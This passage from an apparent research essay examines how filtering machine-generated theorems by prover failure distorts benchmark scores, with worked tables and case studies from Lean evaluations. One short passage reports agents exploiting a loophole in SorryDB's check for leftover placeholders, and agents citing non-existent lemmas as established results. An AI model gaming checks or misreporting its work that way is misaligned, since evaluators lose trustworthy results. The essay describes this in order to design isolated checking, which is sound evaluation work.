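The last row is the most relevant to a failure filter because it shows that being hard for the prover does not by itself make a lemma useful for learning to solve other problems. When the Conjecturer didn't see a target, it still produced many lemmas that were difficult for the Solver, but training on them did not help the Solver with the target problems.

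The evidence that the Guide improved the Solver is weaker than the evidence that it kept the lemmas clean. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so a gap of 1.6 points could be noise. The full method was ahead at every stage of training, which is stronger evidence that the Guide helped. But the version without the Guide also beat the baseline by a wide margin, so a generator can produce very unnatural statements and still be useful for training.

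Bailey and colleagues also found that the full method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 target problems that the baseline never solved. These problems were selected because the baseline failed them, so its score on them is zero by construction. The full method also ran for eight million attempted proofs, compared with four million for the baseline. Luck may play only a small part, since about 1,200 attempts at each problem had failed, but measuring its effect would require a second run of the baseline.

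In their best-known result, the seven-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets after 6.3 million attempted proofs than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version solved with four attempts per problem. The small model had trained on these problems and attempted many of them well over a thousand times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The comparison shows that a lot of computation can make up for size on a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show that the small model is the better prover.

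### Many proved theorems, little variety

Chen and Li model mathematically how self-play can prove more and more theorems without covering much new ground. They treat theorems as nodes of a graph, where an edge can join two theorems only if every prover in a given class, such as all language models of a certain type, has nearly the same success rate on both. For example, if the allowed difference is ten percentage points and the class has two provers, one scoring 90% and 85% on two theorems and the other 40% and 45%, an edge can join them. If the class also has a third prover that scores 80% and 20%, an edge can't join them.

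In the simplest version of Chen and Li's model, the conjecturer moves at random from theorems in the current training set to neighbouring theorems in a graph. The prover trains on these, and the process repeats. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds if the graph is well connected, meaning that for any finite set of theorems, at least a fixed fraction of the edges touching the set lead out of it.

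The theorems the prover learns may still be nearly all alike. Chen and Li give the example of arithmetic problems of increasing complexity. They measure variety by counting the theorems within a fixed number of steps of a theorem the prover already knows. In their illustration, two provers each know six theorems. One prover's theorems are all in a single cluster, while the other's are spread over two clusters, so more theorems lie within one step of them. Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that favours neighbours leading to different parts of the graph.

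This theory rests on strong assumptions, and nobody can draw the real graph, but it explains why a filtered pool's size is a poor guide to its variety. The filter provers failed on every survivor, so their record can't show whether a thousand statements come from one cluster or fifty. A prover from outside the panel would have different success rates on the survivors, and its results would start to show which ones belong together.

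### What the loops leave behind

The collapse in these experiments is only indirect evidence about test pools, because it happened in generators that trained for many rounds on their own successes. If a builder runs a fixed generator once and filters the output, the filter still keeps any clutter that was there, but clutter doesn't build up over repeated rounds. The risk grows if the builder shows the generator earlier survivors as examples and repeats the process. That would be self-play without the rule that the prover must sometimes succeed, so false statements could come to dominate the output, as in the first example above.

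STP's experiments provide more direct evidence, because the LeanWorkbook statements it never proved are themselves a set selected by prover failure. In an Isabelle version of the experiment, Dong and Ma found 131 correct proofs among 2.5 million attempts at the 79,000 statements that were still unproved, so at most 0.17% of those statements were proved. The prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures written during the same training.

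With so low a recovery rate, the unproved statements must nearly all be very hard for this prover or impossible. Dong and Ma examined a random 20 of those left over from the Lean version and judged 13 to be unprovable. Two of the other seven are also false as written:

- One concerns two different natural numbers a and b such that a + b divides a² + b². It claims that ab + 4 is at most the fourth power of their greatest common divisor. For a = 0 and b = 1, this becomes 4 ≤ 1.
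- The other claims that n divided by the nth root of n! is less than (1 + 1/n)ⁿ. The Lean version writes the root as a power with exponent 1/n. Since n is a natural number, Lean rounds that exponent down to 0 whenever n is 2 or more. For n = 3, the claim becomes 3 < 64/27.

At least 15 of the 20 are therefore unprovable. With a sample this small, the unprovable share of all the leftover statements could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine tenths, and errors may be more or less common in generated statements than in translated ones. But a pool of these leftovers would mostly measure translation errors, even though the statements had survived many rounds of attempts by a steadily improving prover.

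Bailey and colleagues tried to remove false statements before they began. They gave another prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview, eight attempts to prove the negation of each candidate and dropped the candidates it refuted. They then removed the easier problems and drew 5,000 at random from those left. GPT-5 mini still judged 1,677 of these (34%) to be unprovable. Some of those judgements are probably wrong, since model judges raise many false alarms, but many doubtful statements evidently remained in the set after the eight attempts at refutation.

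### Does a natural statement have to be a deep one?

A builder could use a model like the Guide to screen survivors for clutter. The remaining statements might not be any deeper, because most of the Guide's rubric concerns form, such as how many claims the conclusion joins and whether any hypotheses are unnecessary. Bailey and colleagues refined the prompt during a long trial run, telling the Guide to mark down flaws they saw in the Conjecturer's output, so it is not surprising that the Guide suppressed long lists of alternatives. A generator trained against the Guide for long enough might start producing a kind of clutter that the rubric doesn't mention.

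The form of a theorem's statement can be misleading about its depth. The classification of finite simple groups is one of the deepest theorems in mathematics, but a strict reading of the rubric could give it a score of zero because its conclusion has four alternatives (cyclic, alternating, of Lie type or one of 26 exceptions). The pigeonhole principle is shallow, even though it has a short conclusion and no unnecessary hypotheses.

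A statement can also look natural and be false. Another unproved LeanWorkbook statement is that if A is a square complex matrix and A times its transpose is zero, then A is zero. This is true for real matrices, because the diagonal entries of the product are sums of squares, but the squares of complex numbers can cancel. If the first row of A is (1, i) and the second is (0, 0), the product is zero, because 1² + i² = 0. The Guide's rubric doesn't cover whether a lemma is true, because in self-play the Solver's proof establishes that. Problems kept by a failure filter have no such proof, so a screen for naturalness would probably let this statement through.

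The relevance rating comes closest to measuring depth, because it is based on whether a lemma would help to prove something else. This resembles the view that a theorem is deep if it leads to other results. Some evidence suggests that the lemmas did help. For the last 300 targets that the Solver proved, the share of a target's lemmas suitable for training rose as the Solver got closer to proving the target. But a Solver that was simply getting better at that type of problem would produce the same pattern. The rating also requires a target that people want to prove, and a pool of machine-written problems kept because provers fail them usually has no such target.

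Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a lemma useful will change as the Solver improves. They judged the Guide by how many targets the Solver proved, which measures usefulness for training. In a direct test of depth, mathematicians would rate a sample of lemmas with their proofs, without seeing the Guide's scores. The sample should contain only cleanly stated lemmas, since otherwise the mathematicians and the Guide could agree just because both give cluttered lemmas low scores.

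## What a filtered pool shows about stronger provers

Suppose a new prover attempts the statements in a filtered pool and proves a quarter of them. Lean's kernel has accepted each proof, so those statements are true and the new prover can prove them within its budget. The 25% score is much harder to interpret than the individual proofs, because it depends on which provers were used to filter the pool.

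### What a proof settles and what a failure leaves open

A proof settles only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended claim. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on Lean versions of conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). One conjecture is that a sequence matches, up to a shift, another sequence printed in a research paper. The Lean version defined the printed sequence as a copy of the first, so a shift of zero immediately proved the formal statement.

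A failure filter would have discarded that statement as too easy, but other mismatches are less obvious. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent, on a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open questions. The agent solved a version with real-valued functions, and Green then told the researchers that he had meant complex-valued ones.

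The check also has to resist cheating, since an agent that controls its own computer could alter Mathlib or the file containing the statement. Some agents in *SorryDB* used a loophole to pass its test for leftover `sorry` placeholders. Adamczewski therefore compiles each proof on a clean system that the agent can't reach, then uses a third system to compare the compiled proof with an untouched copy of the statement.

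When the new prover fails, the cause may still be bad luck, an unprovable statement, prover-specific hardness or depth. Partial proofs can narrow this down a little. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the most promising partial proofs from a random sample of their agent's failures. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. In other cases it relied on lemmas that it called established results but that did not exist. These attempts suggest that the agent had no workable plan, but they don't show whether the missing idea is deep or whether a proof exists.

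### Two equal provers with unequal scores

Bowman and Dahl's objection, that a filtered test can reward a model for being different rather than better, applies to provers too. Suppose provers A and B each prove 400 of 1,000 true statements, with 250 in common. Assume also that each prover gets the same result every time, so luck plays no part.

| | B proves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proves | 250 | 150 | 400 |
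| A fails | 150 | 450 | 600 |

If the builder filters with A, only the 600 statements in the second row remain. B proves 150 of them and scores 25%, while A scores 0%. If the builder filters with B instead, the scores are reversed.

Even a much weaker prover can outscore the filter prover, A, on the filtered pool. If it proves only 200 of the 1,000 statements, and 140 of those are among the 400 that A proves, it proves 60 of the 600 that A fails. It then scores 10%, while A scores zero.

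The results in *SorryDB* show how keeping only the problems a prover fails could make it look weaker than provers it outperforms. The best prover, an agent built on Gemini Flash 3, completed 303 of 1,000 tasks, and all the provers together completed 357. If someone had kept only the agent's 697 failures, the agent would have scored zero and the other provers together would have solved 54, or 8%. The same model without the agent's library search completed only 279 tasks overall, but these included at least six that the agent had missed.

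Comparisons with other provers therefore shouldn't include the zero score of a prover used to filter the pool. In the example above, A would score zero even with fresh attempts.

Selecting problems that a prover has solved causes the opposite distortion. On the 400 statements that A proves, A scores 100% and B scores 63%. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared four versions of their agent on nine problems that the most elaborate version had already solved. The simplest version could at best tie, and it also solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. This is good evidence that those nine problems did not require the elaborate version's extra components. To find out whether the simplest version is as good overall, the researchers would also have to run it on the problems that the most elaborate one failed.

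### Comparing provers that took no part in the filtering

Leaving the filter prover out of the ranking doesn't always make the ranking fair. The next table adds four provers to the example and keeps the same pool of A's 600 failures.

| Prover | Score on all 1,000 | Proves of A's 400 successes | Proves of A's 600 failures | Score on the filtered pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | 250 | 150 | 25% |
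| C | 53% | 380 | 150 | 25% |
| D | 50% | 390 | 110 | 18% |
| E | 60% | 390 | 210 | 35% |
| F | 70% | 395 | 305 | 51% |

C is clearly better than B but ties with it on the filtered pool. D is also better than B but scores lower on that pool. D could be a later model from A's family, which proves almost everything that A proves and shares many of its weaknesses. B gets no penalty for the 150 statements that A proves and B can't, because the filter has removed them.

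The other four provers, C to F, rank in the same order in both columns. Each proves between 380 and 395 of the statements that the filter removed, so removing them affects all four about equally. A filtered pool ranks two provers correctly if they do about equally well on the discarded statements. This is likely when both are far stronger than the filter prover and prove nearly everything it does. It is less likely when the provers are close to the filter prover in strength, or when one shares its base model and the other doesn't. Phang and colleagues found that rankings of language models shifted in such cases.

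Filtering changes the size of the gap between two provers even when it doesn't change their order. E and F are 10 points apart on all 1,000 statements and 16 points apart on the filtered pool, because a difference of about 100 statements is a larger share of a smaller pool.

Scores from different stages of filtering aren't comparable either. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints and gave them to three OpenAI models in turn, with each later model getting only the conjectures still unresolved. GPT-5.6 Sol offered a proof or counterexample for 82 of the 200 (41%), GPT-5.6 Sol Pro for 26 of the remaining 118 (22%), and GPT-6 Astra Pro for 17 of the remaining 92 (18%). Ranking the models by these percentages would reverse their order of strength. The conditions also differed, since the later models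 saw the earlier attempts and couldn't search the web.

No expert has checked these results, although a second run of the same model accepted 84% of them. The mix of problems also changed between stages. The models classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two stages as objects that any specialist would try first. One was a graph with a single vertex, and the researchers suspect that some conjectures had left out an obvious exception. The few counterexamples from the third stage typically took more work. An ordinary failure filter doesn't accept counterexamples, but Jenne and colleagues do, so a conjecture with a missing hypothesis can leave their pool early.

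### Why the first gain looks too large

People will want to use a filtered pool to track progress over several years. Suppose four provers, released a year apart, prove 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% of the original 1,000 statements, and the builder filters with the second. Of the 400 statements the second prover proves, the first also proves 280, the third 300 and the fourth 320.

| Prover | Score on all 1,000 | Score on the filtered pool |
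|---|---|---|
| First | 35% | 12% |
| Second (used as the filter) | 40% | 0% |
| Third | 45% | 25% |
| Fourth | 50% | 30% |

On the filtered pool, a steady improvement of five points a year looks like a 25-point jump followed by a slowdown. The third prover proved 150 statements that the second had failed to prove, but it also missed 100 that the second had proved, and the filtered pool shows only the gains. If the builder gave the first prover a score of zero without running it, as TPTP's maintainers did with their backdated failures, the chart would also hide that the first prover outscores the second on this pool. A fairer chart would leave out the zero and start with the third prover.

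Filtering distorts results little when the prover used as the filter solves few problems. In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures, or 9%. In August Adamczewski reported that Claude Opus 4.8, with a few simple tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture, had resolved 147 of the same 492, or 30%, a gain of 21 points. (A different checking program accepted only 144.) On only the 448 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus failed, Opus would have scored at least 23%, if it had solved all 44 of the others, and at most 33%, if it had solved none of them. AlphaProof Nexus's score of zero on the filtered set would still be misleading, but the filter would have removed too few conjectures to distort the results much in other ways.

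Comparisons over time also need equal budgets. Adamczewski found that models resolved roughly ten percentage points more of the conjectures when spending increased tenfold. With $200 per conjecture, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44 of a random 100. Comparing that 44% with Opus's 30% would attribute gains to the newer model that came largely from the larger budget. With the same $200 limit on the same 100 conjectures, the two newest models were only a few points ahead of the previous generation.

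### When many survivors fall at once

A new tool can raise scores on a filtered pool without any change in the model. In *SorryDB*, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15.4% of the tasks with 32 separate attempts at each. When it could instead read Lean's error messages and revise its answer up to 16 times, it completed 27.1%. On a filtered pool of the 846 tasks that the first setup failed, that setup would score 0%, and the second would solve at least 117 tasks, or 14%. Someone who saw only those two scores might attribute the difference to a better model.

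A new library lemma can have the same effect on a whole group of related statements. Many of the OEIS conjectures come from Peter Bala and claim that two terms of a sequence leave the same remainder when divided by a high power of a prime. The four most expensive conjectures that Adamczewski's models resolved were all of this kind. A similar fact is already known for binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose b things from a. For any prime p of at least 5, the number of ways to choose pb things from pa differs from the number of ways to choose b from a by a multiple of p³. For example, with p = 5, a = 2 and b = 1, there are 252 ways to choose 5 things from 10 and 2 ways to choose 1 from 2, and the difference is 250, or 2 × 5³.

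According to summaries written by a language model, at least two of the proofs rely on a stronger form of this fact, and in one of them the prover had to prove that form along the way. If a future version of Mathlib includes the stronger form, a prover could cite it in one line, and several unsolved conjectures of this type might be solved at once. The prover's score would then jump even though it was no better at mathematics.

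To separate gains due to a stronger prover from gains due to a newer library, a benchmark builder can keep the library version fixed. Provers would then lack improvements that real users have, so it may be better to rerun an older prover with the new library. The part of the gain that the older prover also gets comes from the library.

Groups of related statements also make scores less certain than they look. With 600 independent statements, a score of 25% has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the statements instead form 60 groups of ten, and a prover solves either all or none of each group, the standard error is 5.6 points. A five-point gain that would be fairly convincing with independent statements could then be due to chance.

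### What the filter is good for

Despite these problems, there are sensible reasons to filter, the most practical being cost. If a new prover will almost certainly prove the 400 statements that an older one proved, running it on all of them costs money and adds little information.

The percentage saved is smaller than the percentage of statements removed, though, because failures cost more than successes. In Adamczewski's experiment, Opus spent about $10 on average on each conjecture it resolved and typically used up the whole $50 on each one it didn't. At those prices, testing prover E from the table above would cost about $26,000 on all 1,000 statements and about $21,600 on the 600 survivors. The filter removes 40% of the statements but only 17% of the cost, so keeping a few of the easier statements adds little expense.

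If the builder has removed most of the false statements, scores on a filtered pool also have room to rise, unlike scores on saturated tests such as miniF2F.

The most valuable use of a filtered pool may be to find out what a new prover can do that older ones couldn't. When the new prover solves a problem that survived the filter, there is a new proof to read, and the filter has already set aside the routine ones. A good example comes from a pool of open problems. Take all the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are only 0 and 1, and all those whose base-4 digits are only 0 and 1. Problem 125 in a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators concerns how common the sums of a number from the first set and a number from the second are. AlphaProof Nexus proved that there are arbitrarily large N for which the share of numbers up to N that are such sums is as close to zero as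 you like. Its proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4, and applies this repeatedly to thin out the sums. A score can't measure how original that argument is, but a number theorist can judge it by reading the proof.

Reading the proofs also reveals less impressive gains. If the new prover solves ten of the surviving problems because it uses one library lemma, the builder can give that lemma to the old filter prover and rerun it on those problems. If the old prover now succeeds, it had failed only because it lacked the lemma.

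### Keeping a sample of the solved statements

A builder can keep most of these advantages and still estimate scores on the full set. In the example with A's 400 successes and 600 failures, the builder keeps all the failures and a random 10% of the successes, or 40 statements. Each failure counts once, while each sampled success counts ten times because it also represents nine that were left out. This is called inverse-probability weighting, because each result is multiplied by 1 divided by the statement's chance of getting into the pool.

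Suppose prover C proves 150 of the 600 failures and 38 of the 40 sampled successes. Its estimated score on the full set is

(150 × 1 + 38 × 10) / 1,000 = 530 / 1,000 = 53%

B also proves 150 of the failures, but it would prove only about 25 of the 40 successes, which gives (150 + 250) / 1,000 = 40%. A proves none of the failures and all 40 successes, which also gives 40%. With the weighting, A and B are therefore equal again, and C is better than both. If A's results vary from run to run, A needs to attempt both groups again, because it may now fail on some statements it proved the first time.

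Sampling only 40 of A's successes adds some uncertainty. If one treats the 1,000 statements as the whole population of interest, the standard error is about 1.3 points for C and 2.9 points for B. It is larger for B because B proves some of A's successes and fails on others, so its result depends more on which 40 the builder drew. Sampling 80 successes instead would reduce B's standard error to about 1.9 points.

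The sample has to be random. If the builder keeps the 40 most interesting successes, there is no reason to think they resemble the other 360. Successes can have different chances of being kept, as long as the builder records those chances. For example, with a panel of filter provers, the builder could keep a random half of the statements that only one prover solved, with a weight of 2, and a random tenth of those that several solved, with a weight of 10.

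No weighting works if the builder discards every solved statement, because those statements then have zero chance of being in the pool and their weight would be 1 divided by zero. If B proves 150 of A's 600 failures, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 15%, if it can prove none of the discarded statements, to 55%, if it can prove all of them. The filtered pool contains no evidence to distinguish these cases. Even if B is stronger, we can't assume it proves everything A does, since the best agent in *SorryDB* missed tasks that a weaker version of it completed.

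A builder who still has the same generator and settings can repair the damage by generating a fresh batch, running A on it and drawing a new random sample from the statements that A proves. This becomes impossible once a developer withdraws the model that wrote the statements, so it is safer to save the sample at the start.

Even a perfectly weighted score is only an average over the problems the generator produces. If half of those problems are about inequalities, they make up half of the weight in the score.

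### Problems that people chose

An alternative is to use problems that people have already posed for their own reasons. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on every Erdős problem that then had a Lean version in Google's Formal Conjectures collection. It solved 9 of 353, or 2.5%, including two questions that had been open for 56 years. This rate is meaningful because it includes the failures. When a company announces a few breakthroughs, readers usually can't tell how many problems its system attempted.

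People checked that the nine Lean statements matched the original problems, and two had needed correction. The original wording of problem 125, for instance, didn't specify which kind of density, and the agent first proved a version that nobody had intended. After the researchers corrected the statement, the agent solved it again.

Open problems are also selected by failure, but by the failure of mathematicians instead of filter provers. By definition, people have solved none of the problems on a list of open ones, so a machine that solves 2.5% of them beats the human score of zero. That doesn't make it better at mathematics than people, because the list leaves out everything they have solved.

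How much people have worked on each problem is also unknown, and for many open problems it may be close to nothing. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős problems that AI solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. One of them, problem 397, had appeared on a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The OEIS conjectures have probably been neglected even more often. For 47% of them, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures, so the set also reflects his tastes.

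The researchers also used a language model to help choose the OEIS conjectures. They started with 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting, not famous and good candidates for automatic proof. This selection probably favours provable problems, which is the opposite of what a failure filter does. The success rates of 9% and 30% therefore don't apply to the conjectures Gemini didn't pick. False conjectures do less harm here than in a typical failure-filtered pool, because a system gets credit for disproving a conjecture.

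The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, instead uses problems that people have solved but not published. Its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) contains ten research problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages. Five AI systems had 24 hours and one try at each problem, and about thirty experts graded the answers, which were in ordinary mathematical language. First Proof (2026) reported in October that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems for a total of $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models ProofCouncil uses, solved seven by itself for $36. The one system built on an openly available model solved none.

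A failure on one of these problems is more informative than a failure on a problem that survived the filter, because a proof exists and isn't very long. But a zero can also mean that a system declined to answer, since wrong answers could earn negative marks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system Siege solved three problems and declined to answer five.

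The biggest weakness of the test is its size. If the ten problems were a random sample of similar ones, nine correct answers would be consistent with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, and seven with a rate from 35% to 93%. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best system in the previous round had solved six or seven of ten. The rise to nine may reflect real progress, but the problems were different and may have been easier. The test also has little room left to measure improvement, because every problem was solved by at least one system. Requiring a short human proof guarantees that the problems are solvable, but it excludes those that might still challenge the next generation of systems.

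*SorryDB* comes closest to what people who write Lean proofs need. Its January 2026 version has 5,663 gaps that people left in 78 Lean projects, ranging from teaching material to research. The gaps were not chosen to defeat a prover, and filling one saves somebody work. Nobody knows how many are impossible to fill, though *SorryDB* suggests attempting refutations to find out.

The creators expect people to use better provers to fill gaps in their own projects, leaving harder gaps behind. Several provers may already have failed to fill a gap that is still open in 2027, so later versions could unintentionally become failure-filtered pools. Scores might then stay flat while provers improve. The maintainers could detect this by continuing to run new provers on the January 2026 version, if they exclude solutions the provers might have seen in training.
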